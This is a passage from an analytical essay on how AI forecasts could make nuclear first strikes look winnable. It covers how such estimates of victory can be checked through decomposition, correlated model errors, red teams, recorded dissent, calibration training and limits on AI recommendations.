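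The variety of a nuclear force matters as well as its size. Britain's only nuclear weapons are on submarines, so a reliable way of finding those submarines would threaten its whole force, while Russia would still have missiles on trucks and in silos. An AI estimate that a disarming strike would succeed is therefore more believable when the target is a small force of one kind. But even a 95 per cent chance of success would fall short of the 99 per cent needed in the first section's example. An enemy with only five missiles could also build decoys.

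### Fear of being disarmed

If leaders believe that AI has made an arsenal vulnerable, they may have a reason to strike first even if the belief is false. SIPRI draws this argument from Benjamin Zala's 2024 article, *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* Suppose country A announces that it can find all of country B's missile trucks, although its software doesn't work. If B's leaders believe the claim, they may decide in a crisis that they must launch the missiles before A destroys them. The danger is greater if A's leaders also believe it, because they will then think they can win by attacking first.

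B might also take precautions that raise the risk of an accident. Winter-Levy's examples include driving the trucks faster, cutting radio contact with them, and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike forces to be more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways than states that trust them.

SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. China enlarged its force and did not attack anyone, so its behaviour is better evidence that perceived vulnerability causes arms races than that it causes first strikes.

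### Could AI make planning more sober?

In a piece published by RUSI, Keay argues for exploring millions of scenarios, partly to guard against false hope. He thinks the greatest strategic disasters come less from pure irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how wars will unfold. He imagines a group of specialised AI models working like a military staff. One might map how a conflict could escalate, while others estimate military results, the enemy's perceptions and how a war could end.

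Decisive victories were rare in Keay's simulations, which should discourage anyone planning to win. But simulated leaders who used nuclear weapons usually used them in limited ways, and the wars often stopped short of an all-out exchange. Keay describes limited nuclear war as dangerous but "not purely suicidal". A planner who wanted to show that a war could pass the stopping test might quote the finding about limited war and ignore the one about victory. The article does not report how often wars ended in decisive victory or stayed limited.

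Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, makes a more direct case for forecasting in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He opposes letting AI choose targets or courses of action, but wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese leaders and their objectives to estimate how China would respond to different attacks. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan, China, with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

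A commander who had assumed that a conventional attack could not lead to nuclear war might well reconsider if a model forecast a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. But Peters made up these figures as an illustration, and he cites no test in which a model produced accurate ones. If the real chance were 40 per cent, the same forecast would encourage an attack that the commander ought to reject. Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is reasonable, but nobody has shown that AI can do this for nuclear war. He also suggests using the model to find the nuclear strike most likely to end a war, but that search would be subject to the optimizer's curse.

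Others expect AI to help leaders think clearly in a crisis. The book chapter *AI Nuclear Winter or AI That Saves Humanity?* suggests that it might counter emotional reactions and faulty reasoning. Horowitz adds that software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give a president more time to think. These are good arguments for better warning, but a president with more time could still rely on the same mistaken forecast of victory. Horowitz also says that it is too early to measure how AI affects nuclear stability, so neither the case for improvement nor the case against it has direct evidence.

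The best evidence that a computer model can challenge false hopes is still Tsygichko's work for the Soviet General Staff. By his account, the General Staff suppressed his findings. A warning from an AI system would likewise help only if commanders accepted it. Horowitz observes that people often trust a technology too much when it is new and too little after it has improved. A staff might therefore believe an overoptimistic estimate from an early system and later reject a realistic one from a better system.

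## How can an estimate of victory be checked?

Commanders do not have to accept or reject an AI estimate whole. They can take it apart and see which pieces hold up. Suppose State A's staff tells the president that an attack on State B has "about a 90 per cent chance of success". B keeps its nuclear missiles in silos and on trucks. The plan needs four things to happen, and A's software has estimated the probability of each:

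- A cyberattack stops B from launching its missiles before A's warheads land: 0.9.
- The warheads destroy every silo: 0.95.
- The software finds every missile truck in time for A to destroy it: 0.9.
- B's government then accepts A's terms: 0.9.

The staff's 90 per cent is roughly the average of these figures. But the attack succeeds only if all four things happen, so the staff should have multiplied the figures. If the four things are independent, the chance of success is 69 per cent.

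There is some evidence that breaking a plan into parts makes people less optimistic. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott recommends this as a remedy for the planning fallacy, though the research she cites was about how long tasks take, not war.

### Taking the 90 per cent apart

A government that needed a 99 per cent chance of success, as in the first section's example, could stop asking questions at an estimate of 69 per cent, because that is already too low. A government that thought conceding was nearly as bad as nuclear war might still be tempted to fight at 69 per cent, so its advisers should keep asking questions.

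They should first ask which test of winning the staff used. The stopping test requires all four steps, since the war ends when B accepts A's terms. The disarming test requires only the first three, which gives 77 per cent. The president cannot tell from either figure whether A would end up better off than if it had conceded.

That depends partly on which consequences the staff left out. Suppose it ignored soot from burning cities, and the soot would cause a famine in A even if the attack succeeded. The chance of success would still be 69 per cent, but success would be worth less. In the first section, success was worth 0 and conceding −10. If the famine lowered the value of success to −20, conceding would be better than winning, and even certain success would not justify the attack.

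Next, the advisers ask how many plans the software compared. If this one ranked first out of 1,000, its estimate is probably too high, and the staff should lower it towards the average for such plans. If that average is 50 per cent and the staff moves the estimate halfway, it falls from 69 to about 60 per cent.

The 69 per cent figure is also based on the assumption that the four steps succeed or fail independently. Even if each of the four figures is right, the chance that all the steps succeed could be as low as 65 per cent, if no two failures happen together, or as high as 90 per cent, if failures coincide as much as possible. The staff could therefore defend its original claim by showing that one fault lay behind every failure. There is reason to expect the opposite in this plan, because a cyberattack that cuts B's leaders off from their missiles may also stop them from ordering a ceasefire,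 so success at the start makes success at the end less likely.

A fault left out of the four figures is more dangerous. McDonnell and colleagues list several faults that could affect many parts of a plan, including poor training data, unpredictable interactions between AI systems, and enemy action against those systems. Suppose there is a one in four chance that A's database of B's forces is badly out of date, which would ruin the attacks on both the silos and the trucks. The chance of success would then fall from 60 per cent to 45 per cent.

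B's response could also lower the chance of success. The software learned from B's peacetime exercises how to find the trucks. If B noticed A's preparations and scattered the trucks, the chance of finding them all might drop from 90 per cent to 50, and the chance of success would drop from 45 per cent to 25.

These corrections are invented. Other advisers might choose milder ones, or find that the staff had underrated a step, so the 25 per cent is no more reliable as a forecast than the 90. But none of the corrections is extreme, and a president who has seen them knows that changes of this size can lower the estimate from 90 per cent to 25.

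### Which inputs has anyone tested?

The figure for the silos probably has the best support, because countries test their missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction on how the armed services should test theirs. The services must run enough tests to estimate each weapon's reliability and accuracy, and then enough every year to notice if either has got worse.

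Strategic Command does not include in damage expectancy the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time, although the services estimate it. Hayes gives the example of a missile with a reliability of 0.9. If its crew has, for illustration, a 0.85 chance of receiving the order and acting on it, the combined probability is 0.765. The omission probably matters less to a country that strikes first, because its communications are still intact.

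In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, but that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well. Hayes doubts that a peacetime record is a good predictor of performance in war. He cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who argued that communications would fail and recover throughout a nuclear attack, and that any single probability would rest on too many assumptions to mean much. Hayes also suggests that such figures could make a president feel falsely in control and more inclined to act, but he gives no example of this happening.

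A can partly test its search software by following B's trucks in peacetime. It can't try the cyberattack on B's real network without risking discovery, and it has no way to test whether B's government would surrender. An expert's estimate of 0.9 for that last step may be too high. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that statements national security officials rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. Using 0.57 for B's surrender, with nothing else changed, would lower the original estimate from 69 per cent to 44 per cent. But the officials were answering quick survey questions, and careful analysis can do better. The same article cites a study that found 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were too cautious overall.

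Some doubts would remain no matter how much work went into the estimate. More data can't reveal what B's leaders will decide if they don't yet know, and no calculation can settle how A should weigh a concession against a million deaths. A staff also can't correct for an effect nobody has thought of.

### Second opinions

A president might ask several other AI systems to check the first one's estimate, but this helps less if they all make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Faulty answer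 keys may explain some of this, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI system that checks another's war plan could miss mistakes for the same reason.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on questions about world events. If the models' errors are of similar size, averaging three such forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if the errors were independent. The correlation makes the models look more alike than they are, though, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

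A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98 per cent. A staff should therefore find out why one model disagrees instead of outvoting it, although they can't tell from the disagreement alone which model is right. None of these studies tested military planning.

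A check is more likely to be independent if it uses different data and methods, or different people. One way to involve different people is to use a red team, a group whose job is to defeat a plan, often by playing the enemy. A's red team would look for ways to hide B's trucks. The evidence for this kind of review comes from individual cases. For example, Kistiakowsky's review found that planners had left out fires, but they went on leaving them out. No one seems to have measured whether red teams make nuclear estimates more accurate.

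### Dissent

Organisations can also require staff to record their disagreements. This would have preserved the German planners' early doubts about the Schlieffen plan, but it would not have forced anyone to act on them. McDermott recommends appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group, but warns that groups often win such people over or push them aside. Cyrus Vance, President Carter's Secretary of State, opposed the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. According to McDermott, Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance was away.

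Written records also can be scored later. Researchers could judge the Canadian forecasts only because analysts had written them down. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites another study, which examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. The early judgements were quite overconfident, and later ones were better. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that keeping score caused the improvement.

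### Ranges, rewording and training

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single score when the inputs are uncertain, as Bunn and Tsipis argued about Minuteman missiles. But a range covers only the uncertainties that analysts considered, and a range for blast damage would have left out fire. Vague words are no better, since statements that officials in Friedman's study called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. There is little evidence on whether leaders make better decisions when they see a range, and a leader who wants to attack can still cite its highest figure.

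Staff can also put the same question to an AI system many times, shuffling the options and swapping the countries, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. Repetition can expose unstable advice, but not a mistake the model makes every time. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, the most consistent model also chose nuclear use most often, so consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious.

Reversing a question tests for bias more directly. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the opposite. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100 per cent, but came to 110. A's staff could ask some experts how likely B is to give in and others how likely it is to fight on. If the averages added up to 130 per cent, at least one would be too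 high.

Training has the best experimental support of any of these safeguards, but its effect is modest. In the same study, the training was two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence. Officials who read it had an average Brier score (the squared error of their probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution, which would not help analysts who are already too cautious. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

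McDermott also wants leaders to practise with checklists before a crisis, including questions such as "What are your critical values?" She points out that checklists in hospitals saved more than 100,000 lives a year. Hospitals can count deaths before and after a change, but nobody can do this for decisions about nuclear war. A checklist could at least ensure that someone asks what counts as winning in a given estimate.

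### Limits on AI recommendations

Some people would let AI describe and predict but not recommend, which is roughly Peters's position. Governments have also promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Neither limit would have kept the 90 per cent figure from A's president, because the figure was a prediction and people presented it.

A might achieve more with a narrower rule that forbids its software to merge tested and untested estimates into one score. The president would then see the 0.9 estimate for B's surrender beside a note that nobody had ever tested it. The rule would also have exposed the staff's arithmetic mistake. No experiments seem to have compared nuclear decisions with and without such a rule.

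### Secrecy

Outside experts could do many of these checks, but governments do not let them see the plans. The Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, asked for Strategic Command's testing instruction in 2018 and received a censored copy in 2020. Readers can see the formula for damage expectancy, but not how many tests the command requires, how confident it must be in the results, or how reliable its communications are. The command also withheld some unclassified passages because readers might combine them to deduce secret information.

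A has good reasons for this secrecy, since B would exploit any weakness that A published. A could still publish how its software performs on fictional wars whose outcomes can be calculated with arithmetic. That would reveal little about A's real plans, but it would test only the software's reasoning, not its information about B.

A government can also give a few outsiders access, as Eisenhower did with Kistiakowsky, but they may have to rely on the same intelligence as the staff. Suppose three companies build AI systems for A, and all three systems put the chance of finding B's trucks at 0.9. Their agreement could mislead the president if the companies had trained them all on the same secret satellite pictures, in which an analyst had labelled some of B's decoys as real trucks. A reviewer could discover this only by examining the pictures and checking the labels against another source, which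 A may not have.
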